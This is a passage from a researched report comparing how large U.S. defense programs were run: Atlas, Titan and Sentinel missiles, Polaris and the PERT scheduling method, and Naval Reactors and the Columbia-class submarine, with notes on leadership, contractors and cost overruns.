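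In February 1955 the Air Force banned Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for any ICBM program it advised. Other contractors were still uneasy because they had to share their technical knowledge with Space Technology Laboratories, the part of the company that worked for Schriever, and they expected it to become a competitor. Space Technology Laboratories became a separate subsidiary in late 1958, but it still belonged to a parent company with manufacturing interests.

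A House subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield proposed removing the profit motive altogether. In response, the Air Force set up the Aerospace Corporation in mid-1960 as a nonprofit that would do systems engineering but no production. By 1964 it had 1,600 scientists and engineers, a fifth of whom had doctorates. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Space Technology Laboratories kept its role on Atlas, Titan and Minuteman, a later ICBM. So the reform came too late to explain the success of those missiles.

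The program is a difficult case for the condition of in-house expertise. Johnson writes that neither Schriever nor his scientific advisers believed the Air Force had the technical skill to manage the program. Holwitt, himself a naval officer, gives much of the credit to military engineers. One was Colonel Edward Hall, who had a master's degree from the California Institute of Technology and whose work on rocket fuel and design led to several of the missiles. Both accounts could be right. The Air Force had enough good engineers to question its advisers and take over a failing project, but too few to coordinate a whole missile. It hired a firm to do that work, and the firm was not allowed to profit from the hardware.

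### Concurrency and a backup missile

Schriever popularized the word "concurrency" for overlapping testing and production. The Air Force had a better reason to do this with missiles than with aircraft. A prototype aircraft can fly dozens of tests, but a missile flies only once, so even the test program needed a production line. Gardner justified the expense by saying, "We have to buy time with money."

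The office also used parallel development. In the winter of 1954–55 its engineers could not predict which parts of Atlas would work. In March 1955 Schriever persuaded his commander to support a two-stage backup, which became Titan. He also hired a second contractor for some components. If one firm's design failed, another was already under way, and each firm knew it could lose work to its rival. By May the office was also developing Thor, a shorter-range missile. The Navy later set up its own missile office.

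This approach produced weapons quickly. Thor reached Britain in August 1958, and the Air Force manned its first Atlas battery in September 1959, five years after Schriever took command. Minuteman entered service in October 1962.

Financial control was much worse. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers could issue binding technical directives, but they often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings, and designs changed without any written record. When contracting officers compared the official directives with what the firms were actually building, they found cost overruns that no existing or planned funding could cover. In June 1956 an investigating committee concluded that nearly everyone had cared more about speed than about regulations. Agreeing on new procedures then took more than six months.

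The missiles were also unreliable. Early Atlas tests often failed, and by the late 1950s the Air Force had missiles that failed more than half the time. Rocket engines shake the whole vehicle at many frequencies at once, which can break joints and electrical connections far from the engine. No group of specialists could solve such problems alone. In 1959 Congress began to question programs that cost far more than predicted and did not seem to work. The first Atlas battery therefore succeeded more in meeting its schedule than in technical performance.

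The main remedy was configuration control. Engineers kept an exact record of each missile's design, and before changing any part they had to assess how the change would affect the others. Managers required a cost and schedule estimate with each proposed change. Inspectors documented the manufacturing work and reported through a separate channel, which protected them from pressure by contractors or officials. After Thor had suffered a series of failures, Colonel Richard Jacobson took it over and introduced strict quality control.

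In 1962 Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis wrote that concurrency required "MORE formality, not LESS." This qualifies the case for insulated leadership. Schriever gained speed by removing offices that could delay him, but his informal methods also eliminated much of the paperwork that kept engineers, lawyers and accountants informed. Later controls restored this paperwork without bringing back the 38 approvals.

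### Sentinel's baseline and cost breach

Sentinel will replace Minuteman III, which has been in service for more than fifty years. The Air Force started the program in 2016, with Northrop Grumman as the prime contractor. In September 2020 the program received Milestone B approval, which allows a weapon to enter full development. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original estimates as a cost of $77.7 billion and initial capability in 2029.

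In January 2024 the Pentagon declared that the Sentinel missile program was in critical breach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires a formal review when a weapon's unit cost grows past a set limit. Sentinel was then on course to cost about $160 billion, more than double the baseline. In July the Pentagon decided that the missile was too important to cancel, but it revoked the program's Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring. It estimated that the modified program would cost $140.9 billion, and the widely quoted increase of 81 percent refers to this cheaper version.

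Officials blame the breach on the infrastructure rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman network, but *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that analysis showed much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. The 2023 plan had also assumed that the program would reuse 80 percent of the existing utility corridors. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided that building 450 new silos would be more effective than converting the old ones.

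This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) found that software was progressing more slowly than expected and its design was not final. The program also needed to finish designing the launch facility and develop an integrated master schedule. The condition of the fifty-year-old silos was part of the task, but management chose to approve a baseline that depended on reusing hundreds of them.

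### The restructured program in late 2026

The Pentagon has since given Sentinel something like Schriever's chain of command. In August 2025 it created a single manager position for several major Air Force weapons, and General Dale White took the post that December. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) explains that the manager reports to the deputy secretary of defense and has direct authority to make decisions. White's job is broader than Schriever's, though, because besides Sentinel he is responsible for Minuteman III, the B-21 bomber and the F-47 fighter.

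In August 2026 the Air Force and the Army Corps of Engineers formed a joint construction task force with an initial staff of 18. Its commander compared it to the office the Corps created in 1960 to build sites for Atlas and its successors, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*.

The missile itself has made visible progress. The Air Force assembled a full-size inert version upright in September 2026. On December 2, Northrop Grumman announced that the Air Force had approved the start of flight tests in 2027, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*. In February, GAO had reported that the first flight was planned for March 2028, about four years later than originally estimated. The Air Force now expects initial capability in the early 2030s.

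The cost and the construction plan are less certain. The Air Force aimed to win a new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026, but new cost figures were not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. In October the service began another environmental review because the restructured program will build new silos instead of converting the old ones. As many as 120 of the new silos may stand on land the Air Force does not own, according to Hadley. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that the service expects to finish the review in spring 2028. Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

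### Differences in organization and in the task

| Subject | Atlas and Titan | Sentinel | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program head | Schriever gained control of decisions and money in 1955, before Atlas flew | A manager with comparable authority arrived in 2025, five years after development began | Organization |
| Technical direction | Ramo-Wooldridge, which could not make the hardware | Northrop Grumman, the prime contractor, also builds the missile | Organization |
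| Backup | Titan was in development alongside Atlas | The Air Force reconsidered its basing plan after the breach | Organization |
| Ground system | Builders prepared sites for a new kind of weapon | Builders must replace more than 600 facilities and lay about 5,000 miles of fiber-optic cable while Minuteman III stays on alert | Task |
| Effect of delay | The country would have had no ICBM | The old missile can stay in service, at growing risk | Task |
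| Construction approval | Lump-sum funding, with review afterward | Environmental review of sites and cable routes | Law |

Technical direction is probably the most useful organizational comparison. In 1954 Ramo-Wooldridge reexamined Convair's design before the Air Force committed to it, and the missile shrank by almost half. An equally independent survey of the Minuteman silos before September 2020 might have shown that the reuse plan was unrealistic. New silos would still have been expensive, but the survey could have produced a more accurate baseline. It might also have led the Air Force to start designing new silos several years earlier.

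The size of the construction job is only a partial excuse, because the Corps of Engineers also built the network that Sentinel will replace. But the Corps did not have to work around missiles already on alert, and it had strong political support for moving quickly.

The two programs also had to meet different standards. Atlas had to be ready soon, and its managers paid little attention to cost. Sentinel has to stay close to an approved budget under a law that did not exist in the 1950s. Atlas might well have exceeded a similar limit, given the overruns that contracting officers found in 1956.

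White's appointment will not be a clean test of insulated leadership either, because he took over after the Air Force had abandoned the plan to reuse the silos. Any improvement could come from his authority, the new design or a more realistic estimate.

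## The Navy's Polaris missile program

Polaris was the first American ballistic missile that a submarine could fire while submerged. The US Navy developed it in the same years as Atlas and Titan, under a program head with authority much like Schriever's. The program became known worldwide for a scheduling method called PERT. But when the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people who had worked on Polaris, each group said somebody else had used it.

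### A new office between two bureaus

In 1955 a presidential panel under James Killian recommended a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles for use on land or at sea. Two of the Navy's bureaus, the departments that developed and bought its equipment, were already working on sea-based missiles. According to the Naval Submarine League, responsibility was divided between the Bureau of Aeronautics and the Bureau of Ordnance, and both wanted to lead. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new head of the Navy, chose neither bureau to lead. On November 8, 1955, he ordered the creation of a Special Projects Office, according to a Navy document quoted in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026).

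Burke chose William Raborn, a naval aviator who had worked on missiles, to direct the office. In an oral history, Raborn recalled hearing that his appointment was partly a bargain in which the Bureau of Aeronautics got its candidate as director and the Bureau of Ordnance provided the office's administrative support. The office therefore made its own decisions but relied on a bureau for services such as contracting and personnel.

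The office's first task was to adapt the Army's Jupiter missile for ships. Jupiter burned liquid fuel, and tests with mock-ups showed that a missile toppling on deck could cause a fire and explosion. Solid fuel was safer but too weak until Navy-sponsored researchers added far more aluminum powder than textbooks advised. Scientists also expected nuclear warheads to become much lighter. With the stronger fuel and a lighter warhead, a missile could be small enough for a submarine, and in late 1956 the Navy left the Army project to build one.

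Burke asked his senior admirals for advice, and none was enthusiastic. Most expected the missile to fail and to take money from their own programs. Burke went ahead and gave Raborn a memo granting him top priority on anything he wanted. Any officer who could not meet a request had to go with Raborn to Burke at once, and only Burke could refuse it. Raborn carried the memo in his shirt pocket but showed it only once or twice.

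The secretary of the Navy had also delegated his authority to Raborn in writing. Raborn used it to hire his main contractors by telegram and told the secretary afterward. Choosing them had taken about a month. Each company had one day to present its ideas and had to name the engineers it would assign.

His authority was weaker outside the Navy. When civil service officials would not approve a senior grade for his chief civilian planner, he needed a friend in the White House to overrule them.

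The office was originally supposed to put Polaris to sea in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Navy moved the date to December 1960. To save time, according to the Defense Department, shipbuilders cut the hull of an attack submarine in half and added a missile compartment. The submarine, renamed *George Washington*, fired its first Polaris on July 20, 1960, and went on patrol that November, five years after Burke created the office. (Its reactor came from a separate organization, Naval Reactors.)

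### Who paid for Polaris

Burke argued that Polaris was a national program and should not be paid for from the Navy's share of the defense budget. He lost this argument (Papadopoulos 2021, *Selling a Strategy*). In January 1958 the Defense Department gave Polaris an emergency priority that let Raborn draw on the Navy's budgets for research, weapons, shipbuilding and construction. Between fiscal years 1956 and 1961, the program absorbed 97 percent of the growth in the Navy's budget.

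The Navy canceled two other missiles and a seaplane to help pay for Polaris. The fleet shrank from 967 ships in July 1957 to 812 three years later, although aging ships and rising prices also contributed. Polaris had stable funding because the Navy took money from other programs. The admirals had been right to expect this, although they were wrong about the missile itself.

### Sapolsky's political explanation

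In *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky (1972) set out to explain how a government bureaucracy succeeded, focusing on how the program's supporters dealt with outsiders who could harm it. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, he argued that a weapons program needs a favorable environment, meaning both a technical opportunity and political support. It also needs skill in bureaucratic politics, because it must compete for money and answer its critics. Sapolsky considered the environment and the political skill necessary but not sufficient, since somebody still has to develop the technology.

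Pryce's *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (2011) lists the four strategies that Sapolsky identified. One was differentiation, which means securing resources by showing that a program offers something its competitors do not. Raborn's officers told audiences that a submarine could hide in the ocean with its missiles always ready. In public they presented Polaris as an addition to land-based missiles and never criticized the Air Force. But in January 1961 the Special Projects Office issued *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems*, which included a comparison of cost-effectiveness.

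Another strategy was co-optation, or bringing potential opponents into the program. The office funded the research of scientists who might otherwise have criticized it. Raborn's treatment of the Bureau of Ships, which built the submarines, also fits the definition. He asked its chief for an admiral, made that admiral his deputy and gave him a bigger office than Raborn's own. The shipyards could then take orders from an admiral from their own bureau.

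Sapolsky defined moderation as giving up short-term gains to build lasting support. Raborn's rule against criticizing rival missiles is a plausible example. The remaining strategy, managerial innovation, meant winning independence by introducing techniques, chiefly PERT, that appeared to show unusual competence.

The usual case for insulated leadership leaves out strategies like these. Burke's memo protected Raborn from other naval officers but not from Congress or the Budget Bureau, so he had to keep earning his freedom by briefing committee chairmen before hearings and taking budget officials through his plans. He once went too far by sending the next year's program to the treasury secretary before the secretary of defense had seen it.

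### How PERT works

In January 1958, a team from the Special Projects Office, the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile contractor Lockheed began work on the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains why it wanted something better than its weekly progress charts. Milestones on the charts used vague words such as "test" and "evaluate," so people could disagree about whether a contractor had reached one. A chart could also show part of the system in good shape while a small delay threatened something much more important. The team thought a full plan might need 5,000 events, too many to analyze without a computer.

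In PERT, an event is a definite point in time, such as the completion of a rocket motor. An activity is the work between two events. Planners draw the events and activities as a network that shows which work must wait for other work. Engineers then give three estimates of how long each activity will take, and the planners combine them:

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

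Suppose two teams are preparing a test missile. One builds the motor and the other builds the guidance unit, and the launch crew needs both. All times are in weeks.

| Activity | Must follow | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Build motor | Nothing | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| B. Test motor | A | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| C. Build guidance unit | Nothing | 8 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
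| D. Check guidance unit | C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E. Assemble and launch | B and D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The path through the motor work takes 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 weeks, and the path through the guidance work takes 11 + 2 + 3 = 16. The motor path is the critical path, the longest route through the network, so any delay on it delays the launch. The guidance team has one week of slack. If its work slips by three weeks, its path grows to 19 weeks and becomes critical. A manager with limited money for overtime should therefore spend it on the motor first, while monitoring guidance.

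PERT also estimates the chance of meeting a date. The usual method gives each activity a variance of ((pessimistic − optimistic) / 6)² and adds up the variances along the critical path. Here they total about 5.9, giving a standard deviation of 2.4 weeks. If the total time follows a bell curve, the chance of launching within 20 weeks is about 89 percent.

The method tends to be too optimistic because it ignores paths that are almost critical. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* examines this known source of error by simulation. The launch has to wait for whichever team finishes later, which will sometimes be the guidance team. If the two teams' times vary independently and follow bell curves, the average finish in this example is about 17.7 weeks instead of 17.

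### Whether anyone used it

Laufer and Russell reproduce the central passage from Sapolsky's interviews. No contractor executive said he had used the data from the original PERT system, but many thought the office's technical officers had. The technical officers denied this and pointed to the program evaluators in the planning division. The evaluators pointed to the office's representatives at the contractors' plants, who also said it must have been someone else.

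In Sapolsky's account, PERT was really meant for people outside the program. He credited the office's reputation to "whirling computers, brightly colored charts, and fast talking public relations officers," which kept auditors and comptrollers from interfering. He also wrote that technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realized that Raborn wanted only the appearance of adopting it.

Other accounts also suggest that PERT was of limited use. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a visitor from the research organization MITRE recalls being told during a tour of the Polaris office that PERT was not very helpful for managing projects. Raborn's oral history covers priorities, contractors and even the training of public speakers in detail, but never mentions PERT.

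In 1957, Burke promised that the Navy would have an operational missile submarine within three years. The PERT project did not start until January 1958, so it was not the reason for the earlier date. PERT might have helped the office meet that date, and Mosaic Projects' *PERT* notes that it was popularly credited with saving two years.

PERT's defenders include people who helped create it. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959), three from Booz Allen and one from the Special Projects Office, presented it in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* as a way to measure and control progress. Their paper was more than publicity, since it described a test on one component and discussed difficulties and limitations. Booz Allen still promotes the method in *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, which traces it to a sketch on a hotel tablecloth.

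The best argument for PERT is that the office had a real problem with vague milestones and hidden delays. Sapolsky's interviews were about the data PERT produced, so engineers might still have learned something from drawing a network, even if they never read the computer's output. That benefit would be much smaller than the one the Navy advertised.

Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, agrees with Sapolsky that PERT never played the role people generally claim it did, and criticizes project management researchers for ignoring Sapolsky's findings. Engwall also suggests that planning techniques in general can give different groups something shared to coordinate around, build legitimacy and trust, and help people think of the future as predictable. On this view, PERT could have been useful even if it wasn't an accurate guide to the schedule.

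Even as a display, PERT may have helped by reassuring outsiders, which gave the engineers more time to work undisturbed. But a badly run program could have produced the same charts, so they were a poor reason for confidence in Polaris, even though that confidence proved correct.

### What did the technical work

Sapolsky thought the office developed the missile with fairly conventional methods, mainly decentralization and internal competition. Each major part had its own lead contractor. Lockheed was responsible for the missile and Westinghouse for the launcher, while a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance. Small teams of naval officers followed the work at the contractors' plants every day. Raborn left technical decisions to his staff and stayed away from his senior managers' meetings.

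The office also had considerable in-house expertise. Its technical director, Levering Smith, was a naval officer who had run solid-rocket work at a Navy test station. Raborn brought him in when the program switched to solid fuel, because the first technical director, Captain Grayson Merrill, was not an expert in large solid-fuel motors. Merrill was still in the post when Smith arrived and chose to retire from the Navy soon afterward.

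Raborn disliked formal bidding, which he thought rewarded firms that did not understand the job. He created competition after choosing his main contractors. Five companies tried to make the gyroscopes and accelerometers for the guidance system, and only about two succeeded. Honeywell and Hughes together provided a second source for the whole guidance package. This parallel development let the office judge firms by what they built instead of what they had promised.

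The approach was expensive, and for about two years the contractors worked under letter contracts. Raborn later claimed that finishing three and a half years early had saved $6.5 billion or more, because the program was spending $1.2 billion a year. At that rate, the saving would be only $4.2 billion, and even that assumes a slower program would have spent as much each year.

The office accepted a modest first version to have a working missile sooner. The Killian panel had recommended a range of 1,500 nautical miles, but the first missile, the A1, had a range of 1,200. The A2 reached 1,500 and the A3 2,500. In open ocean, a submarine carrying the A3 could hit a given target from more than four times the area available to one carrying the A1, which made it much harder to find. The Navy eventually built 41 submarines with 16 missiles each.

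The program delivered Polaris iteratively, although the smallest useful version was a nuclear submarine armed with missiles. The office also considered the crews early. Raborn hired a psychologist, Jack Dunlap, whose specialists worked in the contractors' plants and had authority over the equipment's ease of use and repair.

Scholars and engineers disagree about how difficult the technology was. Pryce reports Sapolsky's view that the program delivered on time and on budget partly because it did not try to fundamentally advance the state of the art. Watson (1998) writes that it needed major advances in navigation and guidance, and entirely new technology for underwater launch. The missile's modest range explains some of the difference, because it let the office set easier requirements for each part, even though nobody had combined the parts before.

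### Sapolsky's doubts about the lesson

Sapolsky was unsure how far the case generalizes. He thought Polaris had succeeded for many reasons, some of them unique to the program. Its mission had almost unanimous political support because of the Soviet threat, and the advances in solid fuel and warheads came at the right moment, neither of which a manager can arrange.

The four strategies are also harder to recommend to all programs than to a single one. If every program head had a memo like Raborn's, none would have priority. Only one program at a time can receive 97 percent of a budget's growth.

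## Naval Reactors, a permanent technical office

The reactor in the first Polaris submarine came from Naval Reactors, the office that oversees every nuclear power plant in the US Navy. A naval reactor heats water to make steam for the turbines. It needs no air, so a submarine can stay submerged for months. Like the Polaris office, Naval Reactors began by giving one officer unusual powers. But Congress has since written those powers into law, and the office still has them more than seventy years later.

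### Two posts for one officer

After the Second World War, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), controlled nuclear research and materials, while the Navy's Bureau of Ships controlled submarines, so building a nuclear submarine required both agencies. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer who had studied reactors at Oak Ridge, took charge of nuclear power in the bureau in 1948. In February 1949 he also joined the AEC's reactor division and headed its naval reactors branch.

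When the Navy wanted the commission to build a test reactor, Rickover could write the request as a naval officer and answer it as a commission official, so the two agencies did not have to negotiate through separate staffs. Holding both posts also protected him somewhat, because a superior in one agency could not easily stop work that the other supported. He still had to secure money from both agencies and from Congress.

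Congress became Rickover's main protector. Navy selection boards twice passed him over for rear admiral, which would normally have ended his career, but pressure from the Senate secured his promotion in 1953. He stayed until 1982, when Navy Secretary John Lehman forced him to retire at 82.

President Ronald Reagan then formalized the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The order requires one person to head the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had taken over this part of the AEC's work. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The president approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The secretaries of the two departments can end the term early only if both agree.

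A later president could have canceled the order, so in 1984 Congress provided that it would remain in force until changed by law. The current version of this rule, enacted in December 2025, is in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The director is also a deputy administrator in the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* (2021), he reports through the agency's head but has direct access to the secretary of energy.

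The director's eight-year term is long for a military post, but developing a reactor can take longer. The reactor plant for the new Columbia-class submarine has taken more than one director's term to develop, so continuity also depends on the staff.

### How the office checks its contractors

Rickover interviewed candidates himself, often harshly, to see how they reasoned under pressure. The current director, Admiral William Houston, still interviews hundreds of officer candidates, according to his 2026 *Statement of Admiral William Houston*. The office also trains every sailor who operates a reactor.

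The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2021) describes a small headquarters staff that controls the laboratories, shipyards and suppliers. Private companies do the detailed design and manufacture of major components. A dedicated prime contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, handles purchasing and quality control, according to NNSA's *Powering the Navy*. Under the system Rickover built, a headquarters engineer is responsible for a particular component or subject and reviews the contractors' work on it.

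Suppose a pump maker wants to replace a forged part with a cheaper casting. It submits drawings and test results, and specialists at a laboratory check the calculations. The responsible engineer at headquarters can approve the change, refuse it or ask for another test. An engineer who knew only the contract could check that the paperwork was complete, but would have to trust the maker about whether the casting might crack.

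The office also keeps its own representatives at laboratories and shipyards. Rickover's representatives reported directly to him, and he read copies of the letters his headquarters engineers drafted. He could therefore compare a contractor's account of a problem with one from his own staff.

Most of the laboratory staff, however, work for a contractor. The government limits its dependence on that contractor by owning the laboratories and using them for naval work. GAO's *Naval Reactors* notes that the government brought in a new operator, Fluor Marine Propulsion, in 2018. Replacing a contractor would be much harder if the contractor owned the laboratories.

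Naval Reactors remains responsible for a reactor until its disposal. Engineers examine used cores and compare their condition with the designers' predictions, which gives later designers better data. The office also recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines with cores that had been stored for decades, although it had not refueled one for nearly 15 years.

Naval Reactors' long experience has not always produced good estimates. The Energy Department's cleanup office spent about $117 million demolishing the prototype for the first submarine reactor. Naval Reactors had estimated roughly $870 million after adjusting for inflation, according to ExchangeMonitor.

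### *Nautilus* and the accident record

In 1949 the Navy called for a nuclear submarine that would be ready for sea in January 1955. Rickover's team built a full-size prototype of the submarine's power plant inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert. To save time, they used a form of concurrency, building the submarine's own plant while work on the prototype continued. The prototype started up in 1953, and operators soon ran it long enough to simulate an Atlantic crossing. The submarine, *Nautilus*, first sailed on nuclear power on January 17, 1955.

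The prototype let engineers find faults on land, where a breakdown would not endanger a crew. Ten years after the program began, the Navy had four working nuclear submarines and was building an aircraft carrier with eight reactor plants, according to the Defense Department.

Unlike the bomb and missile programs, Naval Reactors has to treat safety as one of its main results. Exposure to risk is usually measured in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years by December 2024. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, in The Canadian Record, gives a 2025 Navy total of more than 7,700. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) reports no reactor-related accident that led to loss of life at sea.

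This is a strong record, but it cannot establish that the risk is close to zero. If accidents happened at random at an average rate of one per 2,600 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of none in 7,700. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 27 years. The calculation treats old and new reactors as equally safe, which they probably are not.

Soviet experience suggests that the result was not guaranteed. Sailors or shipyard workers died in reactor accidents aboard K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985. The Soviet and American programs differed in many ways besides management, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Rickover's office.

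The American safety record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor probably shut down as well, leaving the submarine without the power to drive to the surface. *Thresher* does not count as a reactor accident, because the reactor did not cause the flooding or harm anyone with radiation. But the loss of propulsion probably contributed to the sinking, and the Navy later introduced a faster procedure for restarting reactors.

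Most published evidence about safety comes from the office itself. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) covers workers' health, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers radiation doses. People who work for Naval Reactors wrote both reports, and Houston approved them. The office also publishes *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2026).

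The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not naval ones, although it has reviewed some naval designs. A serious accident in port would be hard to hide, so outsiders can be reasonably confident that none has occurred. They have less basis for judging near misses or small violations, which the office could record differently than an outside inspector would.

### Conservatism, personal rule and the shipyards

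Critics have long accused the office of favoring one type of reactor. At first it developed two types in parallel. Westinghouse worked on a reactor cooled by pressurized water, which went into *Nautilus*, and General Electric on one cooled by liquid sodium, which went into the submarine *Seawolf*. After leaks in *Seawolf*'s steam system, the Navy replaced its sodium reactor with a pressurized-water one. American naval reactors have used pressurized water ever since.

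The decision had good engineering reasons. Sodium reacts violently with water, which is a serious drawback in a submarine. The Soviet K-27, which used a different liquid metal, had a fatal accident. Keeping to one type also let engineers and crews accumulate experience. The office has improved that type: according to NNSA, the first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, while current cores last more than a million.

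These improvements only partly answer the criticism. The office controls the laboratories, the money and the approval of new designs, so an engineer with a better idea for a different reactor has nowhere else in the Navy to take it. The office's caution is easier to defend when a failure could kill a crew, but it would do more harm in a field where the best design was still unknown.

The office's dependence on Rickover, who ran it for more than three decades, was another concern. He chose its staff and could go to Congress when the Navy opposed him. An equally powerful but less capable director could have done great damage before anyone removed him. Seven admirals have held the post since 1982, and more than half of the program's reactor-years came after Rickover left. So the accident record does not depend on him alone, although his successors inherited his staff, rules and training system.

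Rickover also fought with the shipyards. In the 1970s Electric Boat, the main submarine builder, claimed hundreds of millions of dollars from the Navy for cost overruns, which it blamed largely on design changes. Rickover considered the claims inflated and wanted fraud investigations, but the Navy settled in 1978. His supporters could say he was protecting public money, while the yards saw an official who demanded changes and then objected to paying for them. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which owned Electric Boat.

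### An overrun at the office's own building site

The office's construction project in Idaho is a test of how it performs outside reactor design. The project will replace an aging facility that handles used naval fuel. In September 2018 the office approved a baseline of $1.69 billion, with completion in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. By October 2022 the estimated cost had risen about 78 percent to $3 billion, and completion had moved to late fiscal year 2028.

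GAO attributes the changes to problems including rising construction costs and work that failed to meet nuclear quality requirements. It also found that the office had not obtained an independent cost estimate. The contractor had analyzed the causes of the overruns, but its analysts were not independent of the project's management.

Energy Department rules require an independent analysis when a project exceeds its baseline. Naval Reactors belongs to both the department and the Navy, so it is not directly subject to those rules and follows approved alternatives, which left out this requirement. The nuclear security agency agreed with GAO's six recommendations but considered two complete by November 2024. GAO disagreed and listed all six as open.

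The same exemption makes comparison harder. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found $4.8 billion in cost overruns on the agency's major construction projects. It excluded Naval Reactors projects, partly because they do not report detailed information to the department's project database.

Houston told senators in April 2026 that the office was still having difficulties with the fuel facility and had commissioned independent reviews to check its planning assumptions and improve its performance. Those reviews may address some of GAO's concerns, but they came after years of overruns. Insulated leadership and strong reactor expertise did not prevent an ordinary construction failure, and the office's exemption removed a check that might have exposed the causes sooner.

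### The Columbia-class submarine

The Navy is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to replace the Ohio class, which carries most of America's deployed nuclear warheads. Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor, and Electric Boat is the prime contractor for the submarine. The first boat, *District of Columbia*, will cost about $15 billion. Its reactor core should last for the life of the ship without refueling.

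Design of the Columbia-class submarine's reactor plant began in fiscal year 2010, and construction of the boat began in fiscal year 2021. EPTA's *Columbia Class Submarine* summarizes an early GAO review that listed the reactor among several systems needing more development and testing. The Navy has since reported that the reactor technology was mature in 2018. Defense Daily's *GAO Outlines Columbia Technology And Schedule Issues* reports that GAO found several other critical technologies still immature in a later review.

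| Part of the first boat | Progress |
|---|---|
| Reactor plant | The office reported on-time component deliveries in 2024 and expected every component, including the core, at the yard in 2026 |
| Electric drive | The first production-representative motor arrived late, and testing continued in 2026 |
| Steam turbines | Production delays added to the delay of the boat |
| Bow and stern | Both were late; the bow reached the final yard in November 2025 |
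| Complete boat | The Navy first planned delivery for 2027 and now aims for 2028 |

The account of on-time deliveries comes from Houston, as reported by Zona Militar. Interfax's *ВМС США получат первую стратегическую подводную лодку класса "Колумбия" в 2028 году* identifies the late turbines, bow and stern as causes of the overall delay. The bow arrived several months ahead of a recovery schedule that the Navy and its builders drew up in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

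The estimated delivery date for the whole boat has moved repeatedly. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024) estimated delivery between October 2028 and February 2029, 12 to 16 months late. In June 2025 the Navy's acting chief told senators to expect delivery in March 2029, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Navy leaders tell lawmakers Columbia-sub about 17 months late* (2025).

Progress in early 2026 was slower still. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programs, divided the remaining hours of work by the hours the yard was completing each week and estimated that finishing would take about four years. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that weekly output then rose to nearly 2.5 times the early-2026 pace. Managers had introduced 24-hour shifts, raised wages and worked more closely with suppliers. At the new pace,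 the same work would take a little over a year and a half, so delivery in 2028 is possible if the yard can maintain it.

The office's methods plausibly explain the difference between the reactor and the rest of the boat. Its engineers check components before they reach the shipyard, and before construction began, the Navy reported that the reactor technology was mature. By contrast, GAO has urged the Navy to ensure that Electric Boat's progress reports include the root causes of delays. The Navy agreed that this information was important but disagreed about how to track it, and the recommendation was still open in March 2026.

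The reactor also had advantages unrelated to the office's methods. Naval Reactors could build on decades of similar designs, while the yard had to assemble a much larger new submarine and build attack submarines at the same time. The two jobs also partly overlap, since the office tests the electric drive, and a motor for that drive arrived late. Because the submarine fell behind schedule, a reactor component could reach the yard later than originally planned without delaying anything. A fair comparison would need the original and actual delivery dates for each reactor component.

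## Two state programs for machine intelligence in the 1980s

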